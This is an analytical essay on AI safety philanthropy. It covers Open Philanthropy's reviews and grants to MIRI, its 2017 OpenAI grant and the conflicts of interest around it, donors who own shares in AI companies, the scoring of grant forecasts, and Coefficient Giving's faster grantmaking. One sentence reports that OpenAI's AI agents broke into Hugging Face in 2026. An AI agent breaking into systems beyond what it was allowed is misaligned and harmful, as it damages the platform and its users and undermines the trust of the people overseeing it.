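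The grant was partly a reward for earlier achievements. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with an important role in defining and publicising the problem of giving AI systems the right values, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001. It also credited MIRI with early support for other organisations, including the Center for Applied Rationality. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for its early work on the values problem. But they examined this influence much less closely than the papers, and did not estimate how soon others would have raised the same problem. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, which would reduce the credit MIRI deserved.

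### One favourable review and $3.75 million

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was two and a half times the previous rate and close to the figure Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. Open Philanthropy largely attributed the decision to two changes. It had made more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher.

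Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer but described them as interested in AI safety and rated as outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the machine learning community in general. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

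A funder could reasonably give one such review a lot of weight. If MIRI's work was hard for outsiders to appreciate, praise from a well-qualified outsider was more informative than another lukewarm review. If the review doubled a hits-based funder's estimate of a small chance of very large success, it would also double the expected value of that success, even if most advisers remained unconvinced.

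But the strength of the evidence depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked. If worthless research would still excite one qualified reader in ten, a funder who asks five such readers has a 41% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy had looked for an enthusiast before and failed to find one, yet its explanation of the grant omits how many people it had approached. It could have made the eventual review more convincing by deciding in advance whom to ask and how to weigh a split result.

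The review also addressed technical quality more directly than relevance, which remained in doubt. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years. It expected to renew its support again at that point only if there was a stronger case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine learning programme, or some other new benefit. The three-year grant committed money beyond that date before the reassessment could take place.

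### Later grants and MIRI's own verdict

Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI came to $14.6 million over four grants:

| Year | Amount | Period | Main basis for the size of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Expert review and other considerations |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Favourable review of logical induction; less concern about signalling an endorsement |
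| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Averaged votes of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Averaged votes of a committee |

The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers, who read material from several grantees, discussed it and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) explains that the funder had struggled to understand these organisations well enough to oversee them properly. It also warned other donors that the funder's investigations were sometimes less thorough than they assumed.

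Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) refers to the pros and cons in earlier accounts and reports no new technical review. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the 2020 grant, the largest MIRI had ever received, does the same. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

By then MIRI was mainly working on a programme it had started in 2017 to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by standard machine learning. It kept most of this work private, which made it harder for outsiders to carry out a similar review. Because the grants were for general support, MIRI could spend them on the new programme, although the reviews of 2016 and 2017 had covered only Agent Foundations.

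In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares concluded that this private programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. His conclusion is fairly credible because MIRI had little to gain from admitting failure to its donors. But it does not confirm the 2016 review, which covered different research. MIRI continued to publish work related to Agent Foundations, and a journal accepted a paper that appears to be a later version of "Optimal Predictors", the draft that had divided the reviewers.

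According to MIRI (2025), technical research stopped being its main activity in about 2022, and it has since concentrated on warning the public and governments about the race to build superintelligent AI. MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June that year. Abram Demski, a member of the team, describes the decision in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* as part of the change in strategy. Gillen reports in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski has since joined a new team that plans to continue the work, as has Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of two of the reviewed papers. Some of the people who know the research best therefore still think it is worth pursuing, but their view is not independent evidence that it has reduced the risk from AI.

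### How far expert reviewers agree

Research on grant panels in other sciences suggests how much a funder can learn from one or two reviewers. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with about half for a coin toss. The reviewers therefore shared some standards, but whether a proposal was funded still depended heavily on who reviewed it.

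Pier and colleagues (2018) got a more discouraging result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a score.

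All 25 of those applications had eventually won funding, however, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good ones. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used data on the full range of applications to show that measured agreement can fall to zero among the best applications even when reviewers do distinguish strong proposals from weak ones overall. Expert review may therefore be much more useful for removing poor proposals than for ranking good ones.

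Studies of whether scores predict results point in the same direction. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with scores worse by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread of scores) had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. The relationship held after they adjusted for the applicants' earlier records and institutions. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 projects with scores in the top 20% and found that scores within that group did little to distinguish the more productive projects from the rest.

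These findings transfer only partly to MIRI. The NIH studies measured success by publications, citations and patents, which are weak evidence of lower risk. NIH reviewers also judge plans within established fields, whereas MIRI's reviewers judged finished papers on unfamiliar questions. But if experts in an established field often disagree about good proposals, one enthusiastic review of logical induction should change a funder's view only modestly.

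A funder can reduce the influence of chance by using more reviewers. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, the average of two reviewers correlates with the average of another two at (2 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3), or 0.46. With ten reviewers in each group, the correlation is 0.81. But averaging cancels out only the errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. If most computer scientists undervalued MIRI's conceptual work for the same reason, as Yudkowsky expected, a larger panel would have made the funder more confident in the same mistake.

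## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and conflicts of interest

Within a year of giving MIRI $500,000, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, founded in 2015, that mostly did research to advance the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy promised the money as general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the agreement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board while still leading Open Philanthropy.

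### A grant for influence

OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership instead. In its public explanation, Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. If he succeeded, OpenAI would do more safety research itself, and OpenAI's standing would make such research more respectable elsewhere.

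Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant partly by forecasting OpenAI's influence. It thought AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then quite likely have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was right about OpenAI's importance, but that does not show that the grant was good, because OpenAI's importance would magnify any harm the grant did as well as any benefit.

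Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. To decide on renewal, it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. Only the second renewal question concerns the grant's counterfactual impact. OpenAI could have reduced risk without Karnofsky, or he could have made it slightly less harmful even though it still increased risk overall.

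The three-year grant ended in 2020. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, looked for the review and did not find it, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published one since. It seems to have made no further grant to OpenAI, but this is only weak evidence that it judged the first one unfavourably, because OpenAI had created a for-profit company in 2019 and could raise far more from investors.

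### Whether the grant helped or harmed

In a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky rejected the view that the grant had done more harm than good. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, all else being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. This comparison is a better defence of OpenAI than of the grant, since OpenAI was already operating and would almost certainly have continued without Open Philanthropy's money.

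Karnofsky's other argument was that the board seat gave Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. This assumes that a director without his concerns would have let OpenAI make worse decisions. He did not name any decision he had changed, but directors' discussions are confidential, so outsiders can infer little from this about whether he changed any.

OpenAI produced important safety research during the grant. In 2017 Amodei, Christiano and others at OpenAI worked with researchers at DeepMind on training AI systems from human judgements, a method that companies later used to make chatbots follow instructions. But Amodei and Christiano already worked at OpenAI before the grant, so they would probably have done this research anyway. The method also made chatbots more useful, which helped speed up the industry. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured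 so far to research on aligning superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year.

The 2019 restructuring is a better test of the board seat's value, because Karnofsky was a director at the time. OpenAI capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control. Nobody has published evidence of Karnofsky's part in the decision, though a supporter of the grant might credit him with helping to secure these protections. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised again in 2025, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. It holds 26% of the shares, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

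Critics who call the grant a failure point to November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner, one of the four, then left the board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and had become a director in 2021, the year Karnofsky stepped down. If he helped to bring her onto the board, the grant still had some influence there after he left, but not enough to prevent Altman's return.

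Defenders of the grant can reply that Altman might well have stayed away, and that a good decision can turn out badly. This is reasonable, but the crisis exposed a weakness in the theory of change. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but employees and investors could in practice take the company's work elsewhere. Open Philanthropy could have considered that possibility in 2017, although it was much less obvious before OpenAI had large investors.

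OpenAI's later conduct is also mixed. In 2026 its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. The break-in counts against the claim that OpenAI is a positive force for safety and the outside investigation counts modestly in its favour, but neither is strong evidence about a grant that ended six years earlier.

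People who think the grant was harmful usually argue that it helped OpenAI build more capable AI sooner. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was roughly $30 million. An extra $10 million a year could have paid for many more experiments. This argument holds only if, without the grant, OpenAI would have done less research or accepted worse terms from investors.

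Defenders assume that OpenAI would have replaced the money quickly. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, and it could have created the for-profit company earlier. On this view, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors. This assumption makes the grant look less harmful, but it can also make its theory of change look weaker, because OpenAI would have had less reason to listen to a donor whose money it could easily replace.

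The grant may also have worked as an endorsement. Open Philanthropy had publicly described OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values, which may have encouraged people worried about AI risk to work there. Some would have done safety research, and others would have made the models more capable. Nobody has compared what these people did at OpenAI with what they would have done elsewhere, which a full account of the grant's effects would require.

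Even people who agree on the history could disagree about whether the grant was good. Suppose the board seat had a 10% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, an expected benefit of 0.01 points. If the money also sped up AI enough to raise the risk by 0.005 points, the grant did twice as much good as harm. If the chance was 4% instead, the grant did more harm than good, and nobody can estimate such a chance precisely enough to tell 4% from 10%.

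Some critics want everyone responsible for the grant to lose their influence over AI safety decisions. Punishing people for bad results would discourage risky grants, including good ones, because outsiders notice grants that go wrong but rarely notice good proposals that funders reject. It would be fairer to ask what Open Philanthropy could have known in 2017 and how it treated people who disagreed. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy discusses disagreements with OpenAI about how widely to share AI, but does not weigh the possibility that the money would speed up dangerous research.

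### The relationships behind the decision

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, two of its technical advisers, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the explanation of the grant before publication.

The advisers' role matters most for judging the decision, because Open Philanthropy relied largely on their opinions to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates for a partnership. Two of the four advisers from the MIRI review worked for OpenAI. Their judgement of OpenAI was probably well informed, and it has held up well, but a reader in 2017 could not have known how much of it came from loyalty to their employer.

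These relationships later made the grant harder to evaluate. The Amodei siblings left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because of concerns about the company under its leadership, and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, where he worked on its policy for matching safety measures to its models' abilities. He would therefore have a conflict of interest in judging the grant, since he would be criticising his employer's competitor if he called it a mistake and defending his own decision if he called it a success. Either could be his honest opinion, but an outsider would need other evidence to judge the grant.

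In August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships in its explanations of grants and removed most earlier disclosures from its website. It left a few that people had already discussed publicly. Readers of later grant explanations therefore cannot take the absence of a disclosure as evidence that no relationship existed.

Four kinds of conflict are common in AI safety funding, and the usual remedies work better for some than for others:

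| Conflict | Disclosure | Recusal | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser knows or works with an applicant | Readers can discount the advice, but not by a known amount | Removes the adviser's influence, and sometimes the best-informed opinion | Useful if the reviewer has no ties to either side, but few such people may understand the research |
| An evaluator made the original decision | Warns readers, but does not supply another opinion | A colleague can take over, but may have to judge their own boss | Probably the best remedy, if the reviewer can see private records |
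| A funder has a stake in an AI company | Shows which findings could cost the funder money | Works for a single employee, but not when the stake pays for the whole programme | Can look for bias in past grants, but cannot count proposals that researchers were afraid to send |
| A grantee needs the evaluator to renew its grant | Adds little, since everyone knows | The evaluator can stay out of the renewal decision | Useful if grantees can speak in confidence and the funder does not see who said what |

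Recusal would have been awkward for the OpenAI grant. The two advisers who worked elsewhere could have assessed OpenAI without their fellow advisers, but Karnofsky could hardly recuse himself from a plan that put him on the board. Strict recusal can also make a funder miss good grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund skipped some because of conflicts of interest.

An outside review would have been easier to arrange because the reviewer would not have needed to understand alignment research. Open Philanthropy could have asked a specialist in corporate governance how much one director could achieve, and what would happen to the board seat if OpenAI took on investors. Open Philanthropy did consult other AI laboratories and safety organisations, but it did not publish their opinions.

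OpenAI had other donors, so it had less reason to hide disappointing results from Open Philanthropy than a small research group that relied on its grant. But Open Philanthropy wanted to keep its access to OpenAI, which gave it a reason to avoid criticising OpenAI in public.

### Donors who own AI companies

By late 2026, AI companies and their owners had become potentially very large sources of charitable money. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares with its own shares. Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and they may choose causes other than AI safety.

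The OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants for the following year, compared with the $7.6 million it gave in 2024 (Almeida, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*). It plans to support independent testing of AI models, stronger industry standards and basic safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads this work.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI creates a large conflict of interest. The stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2026, according to Olson. If a grantee found a flaw that lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion, about five times what Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety this year. The Foundation's leaders may still want to find such flaws, but a grantee could reasonably wonder whether finding one would hurt its chances of another grant.

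According to Inside Philanthropy, some of the Foundation's leaders also sit on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can require fixes or delays before the company releases a model. This overlap could help research reach people who can act on it. But a Foundation grantee who criticises a release may also be criticising a decision by people who oversee the grantee's funding.

Older funders have ties to these companies too. Tuna and Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removes the personal gain, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, a rise in Anthropic's value still increases the money available for causes they support. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated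 OpenAI's agents. Readers of the investigation should know that Redwood has this indirect link to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, though the link is not evidence of bias.

Staff also move between funders. OpenAI announced that Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, would lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on diseases. He does not work on AI safety, but similar moves by AI safety grantmakers would leave even fewer outsiders to review grants.

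Anthropic employees share colleagues, information and a financial interest in the company's success, so they could favour similar research without coordinating, although some may support research critical of the company. They can also give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors remain anonymous. A research group may then be unable to disclose how much of its money comes from people who own Anthropic shares.

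According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company's planned fund will start with 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. The one firm restriction Anthropic has published is that the fund will not use those shares for lobbying or political giving. But the fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and much of Anthropic's safety research will remain outside it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

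The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lets grantees of a separate $50 million fund for community groups choose any AI tool, or none, so they do not have to become OpenAI customers. This safeguard would do little for safety researchers, who mainly need the freedom to publish results that embarrass the company.

OpenAI has promised this freedom in a $2 million programme on AI and children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), the research teams control their own conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. The Foundation could adopt the same rule for its safety grants. The rule would protect the results of research already under way, but researchers would still depend on the Foundation for their next grant unless someone independent of OpenAI awarded it.

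## Scored forecasts and faster decisions at Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the deeper review it planned for the OpenAI grant, but it had a less laborious way to check its judgement. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* explains that the organization began recording numerical predictions about its grants in early 2016 so that it could later see how accurate they were. Coefficient Giving reports that its grantmakers still often do this.

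The staff member who investigates a grant writes an internal case for it, with an optional section for predictions. Each prediction has a probability and, ideally, a date. After that date, often when the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator marks the prediction as true, false or not assessed. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, gives examples from several causes:

| Probability | Prediction | What the funder learns if it comes true |
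|---|---|---|
| 70% | The grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018 | The organisation grew as planned |
| 80% | Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant | The funder still likes the work |
| 75% | A trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years | One expert thinks well of it |
| 20% | Researchers will deliberately infect volunteers to test a COVID-19 vaccine by July 2022 | The world changed, though perhaps not because of the grant |

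Open Philanthropy made an early forecast of this kind about Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, to which it gave $5.6 million over five years. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), it gave a 50% chance that, after two years, both the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Meeting both conditions would not show that the centre's research had made AI safer.

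### How the Brier score works

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, points out that if half of a set of statements are true, anyone can be well calibrated by giving every statement a 50% chance. A good forecaster also distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't, an ability known as resolution.

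The Brier score measures both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average for a well-calibrated forecaster |
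|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Investigators get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an investigator believes a grantee has a 70% chance of reaching a milestone but writes 90% to make the grant look better, the expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), the same as for an answer of 50%.

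### The 2022 results

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. Their average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering 50%.

In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), a talk on the same data, Prieto splits the score into its parts. Poor calibration added only 0.004 to the baseline of 0.250, and resolution subtracted 0.037. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213. The investigators had some ability to tell which events would happen, but not much. A forecaster could get about the same resolution by sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 70% happen and one in which 30% do.

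Prieto relays Muehlhauser's explanation that good resolution requires gathering and weighing information about the subject, which investigators rarely did in much detail. They wrote most forecasts in seconds or minutes. A reader of the version Open Philanthropy posted for online discussion suggested another explanation, that investigators had picked the questions they were most unsure about. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21. The volunteers answered different questions and could revise their answers, so their score does not show that they were better forecasters than the investigators.

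The clearest error was at the top of the scale. Investigators gave eight events a more than 90% chance, but only about five, slightly more than half, happened. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each event really had a 95% chance, three or more of the eight would fail less than 1% of the time. But one or two overconfident people could have written all eight predictions. Events at the bottom of the scale had an average forecast of 6% and happened 12% of the time, which is a weaker sign of overconfidence.

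About half the predictions had time horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. Prieto found no clear relationship between time horizon and accuracy, which is surprising because the distant future is usually harder to predict. He suspects that investigators made long-range predictions only about subjects that seemed predictable. If so, the result isn't evidence that they could foresee the distant effects of alignment research. Their accuracy also didn't seem to improve over the years, although improving it was one purpose of the exercise.

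Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published newer figures. The closest later comparison is GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), which covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell's researchers were also slightly overconfident, and they often underestimated how long grantees would take to finish work.

GiveWell could not resolve some forecasts on time. For example, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would rate a water-treatment grant at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but it had not updated its estimate by then. Still, that forecast was about how much good the grant did per dollar, which an alignment funder would struggle to forecast because it has no comparable way to measure the benefit.

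### Milestones and impact

The investigator who writes a prediction usually also scores it, because that person is the funder's main contact with the grantee. Investigators could therefore game their scores, perhaps unconsciously. Suppose an investigator has ten predictions with an average score of 0.217 and adds ten near-certainties at 95%, all of which come true. The average improves to 0.11, though the investigator knows nothing new about the grants. The 2022 data show little sign of such padding, since few scored predictions were above 90%. Generous scoring of ambiguous results would be harder to detect.

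A larger problem is that staff had not recorded whether 602 of the predictions that had come due were true or false, often because they were waiting for a renewal. An average score of 0.29 on those 602 would have erased the staff's whole advantage over always answering 50%. Nobody has shown that the unscored predictions were this inaccurate, but Prieto warns against treating the scored ones as a random sample.

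The results also combine all of Open Philanthropy's causes, from farm animal welfare to AI. A quarter of the focus areas scored no better than 0.25, and the published analysis does not give AI safety a separate score. Even a good score for AI safety would be weak evidence of impact. If a funder gives each of ten hiring targets a 70% chance and the grantees meet seven of them, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated even if all ten research programmes are useless.

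Investigators have good reason to ask about hiring and similar milestones, because other people can check the answers. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, writes that the factors that matter most to a grant decision are nearly impossible to state precisely, or would take too much work. Expert opinion is probably the best of the measures in Prieto's examples for alignment research, but the reviews of MIRI show that the assessment depends heavily on which expert the funder asks.

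Two other gaps matter for AI safety. Only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening, so the scores provide little evidence of whether investigators foresaw harm, which was the central issue in the dispute over the OpenAI grant. The database also covers only approved grants, so it cannot show whether the funder was right to reject other proposals or whether the rejected applicants did the work anyway.

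It is also unclear whether the forecasts changed any decisions. When a reader asked in 2022, Open Philanthropy was unsure and deferred to the decision-makers. Prieto reported that some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions that seemed disconnected from decisions. In the 2026 post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a successful forecaster makes a similar complaint about the whole field and estimates that effective altruist funders have given it nearly $100 million. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that forecasts had informed important decisions, but many of the details were confidential.

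### Shorter investigations and larger grants

Under the standard procedure in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigation typically takes one to three months, or four to six for a complex or multi-year grant. The investigator then seeks approval from a manager and senior leadership. Most grantees do not have to write formal reports. Investigators commonly ask for updates every six months and review a grant's progress when considering renewal.

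Coefficient Giving has since sped up grant decisions in its AI work by shortening investigations and removing some steps. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

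In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, it had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. It had also described shorter investigations as a way to handle lower-risk grants, but it later moved quickly on its largest AI safety grant too.

That grant was $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was founded in June 2026 and that the grant was announced in July. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. It also has a new Agent Foundations team, which Demski and Garrabrant joined after leaving MIRI. Resolution says the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and that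 Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder.

### What the conditions on the Resolution grant test

Coefficient Giving committed $108 million of the grant outright. The other $52 million, about a third, depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power is needed.

These conditions mainly test whether Resolution can use the money. This is a sensible precaution with a new organisation, because Coefficient Giving can spend the $52 million elsewhere if Resolution cannot find enough good researchers. But both conditions concern inputs, staff and computing power, so Resolution could meet them before producing any useful research.

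Successful hiring might still be weak evidence of quality. Good alignment researchers can judge Resolution's plans better than most outsiders and could work elsewhere, so their decision to join is some evidence that the plans are good. But Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, so some may join mainly for the salary.

The number of hires can also overstate what the grant adds. Suppose Resolution hires 40 researchers, 30 of whom would otherwise have done alignment research elsewhere. It would meet a target of 40, but the field would gain only ten researchers, plus anything more the other 30 achieve by working together with more money.

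The need for computing power is even harder to interpret. A team may need more because its early experiments worked, or because they failed and it has to repeat them on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving would have to look at the results to know which.

Conditions based on research results would also have drawbacks. Resolution hopes either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is hard, so requiring positive results could penalise an honest and important negative one. It could also push researchers towards easy problems. A better condition might be a review after 18 months by experts both sides had agreed on in advance. The reviewers would be free to count a convincing negative result as a success.

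### The argument over speed

Coefficient Giving wants to move quickly for two main reasons. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, which would leave little time for research to help. It also expects much more philanthropic money to enter the field, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. On this view, money a grantee receives today is worth more than the same sum in two years.

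Another reason is the funder's shortage of staff. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for its AI teams, a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

Suppose a grantmaker can investigate six $10 million grants a year thoroughly, of which 30% succeed, or twelve quickly, of which 20% succeed. The quick method produces 2.4 successes a year instead of 1.8, but each success costs $50 million instead of $33 million. It suits a funder whose staff time is scarcer than its money. But the slower funder still has $60 million left, and next year it will know more about which research works. Whether the quick method is better therefore depends heavily on how much less useful the money will be later.

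The 2022 forecasts are some evidence for shorter investigations. Even after months of work on a grant, investigators predicted its milestones only modestly better than chance. But they wrote those predictions in minutes, so the scores may understate what they had learned. The database also excludes proposals that were rejected because an investigation uncovered a serious problem, and these may be the cases where investigations are most valuable.

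Critics of the recruitment post doubted that staff time was the limit. One named five established safety organisations that could each use another $10 million, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars with temporary grantmakers who work for a month or two. Coefficient Giving's side replied that some of these organisations wanted other funders, some could use more money productively but not well enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting for staff to investigate them. It also said that staff spend much of their time designing new organisations and finding people to lead them. That is a reasonable answer for new projects, but less so for groups waiting to be investigated.

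Another commenter cited the OpenAI grant as a reason for care and asked for public reflection on what went wrong. With fewer approvers, a conflict of interest or a way that a grant could do harm is more likely to be missed. The studies of grant panels also suggest that a decision made by two people depends heavily on who they are. The risk grows with grant size, because a mistaken $160 million grant can draw many researchers into the wrong project.

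Faster grantmaking could also weaken later evaluation. Investigators usually score their predictions when they review a grant for renewal, and if those reviews also get shorter, investigators may look less closely at what the first grant achieved. In 2022, when the funder gave far less to AI safety, 487 predictions were already overdue for scoring.

Coefficient Giving could protect this evidence without slowing down much. One reader of the 2022 analysis proposed that a colleague who had read the case for a grant should choose the forecasting questions, making it harder for investigators to avoid difficult ones. Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar, but expected it to be hard to do widely because colleagues needed a lot of context and investigators had little time to provide it.

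AI may now remove much of that burden. One person consulted for *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) described AI systems as superhuman at forecasting, and Coefficient Giving's staff already use AI tools to help with grant write-ups. A model could read the case for a grant, propose questions about outcomes and make its own forecast. For Resolution, it could estimate the chance that a frontier lab will be using one of the group's methods by the end of 2028. Someone other than the investigator could then check with the lab whether it is.

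## The outside review of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grants

Open Philanthropy's investigators usually scored their own forecasts. By contrast, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is an early attempt by an outsider to judge a funder's grants by their results. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and spent them on projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future, increasingly in AI safety. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000.

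In its first two rounds, the Long-Term Future Fund mostly supported established organisations and published little about its reasons. A new team that included Oliver Habryka then began to fund individuals and unproven projects. The fund's *November 2018* (2018) reports $95,500 in grants to four recipients after a very short application process. Its *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants totalling $875,150, 18 of them for $50,000 or less.

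The new team was unusually open about its doubts. Habryka recommended $30,000 for a doctoral student although he thought the student's line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. He admired how the student worked, and he relied on the judgment of other researchers who were excited about the results. He wrote that another grant, $10,000 for someone to study, was probably the one he felt least confident about. A later reviewer could compare the grants' results with these explanations.

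### A search of public information

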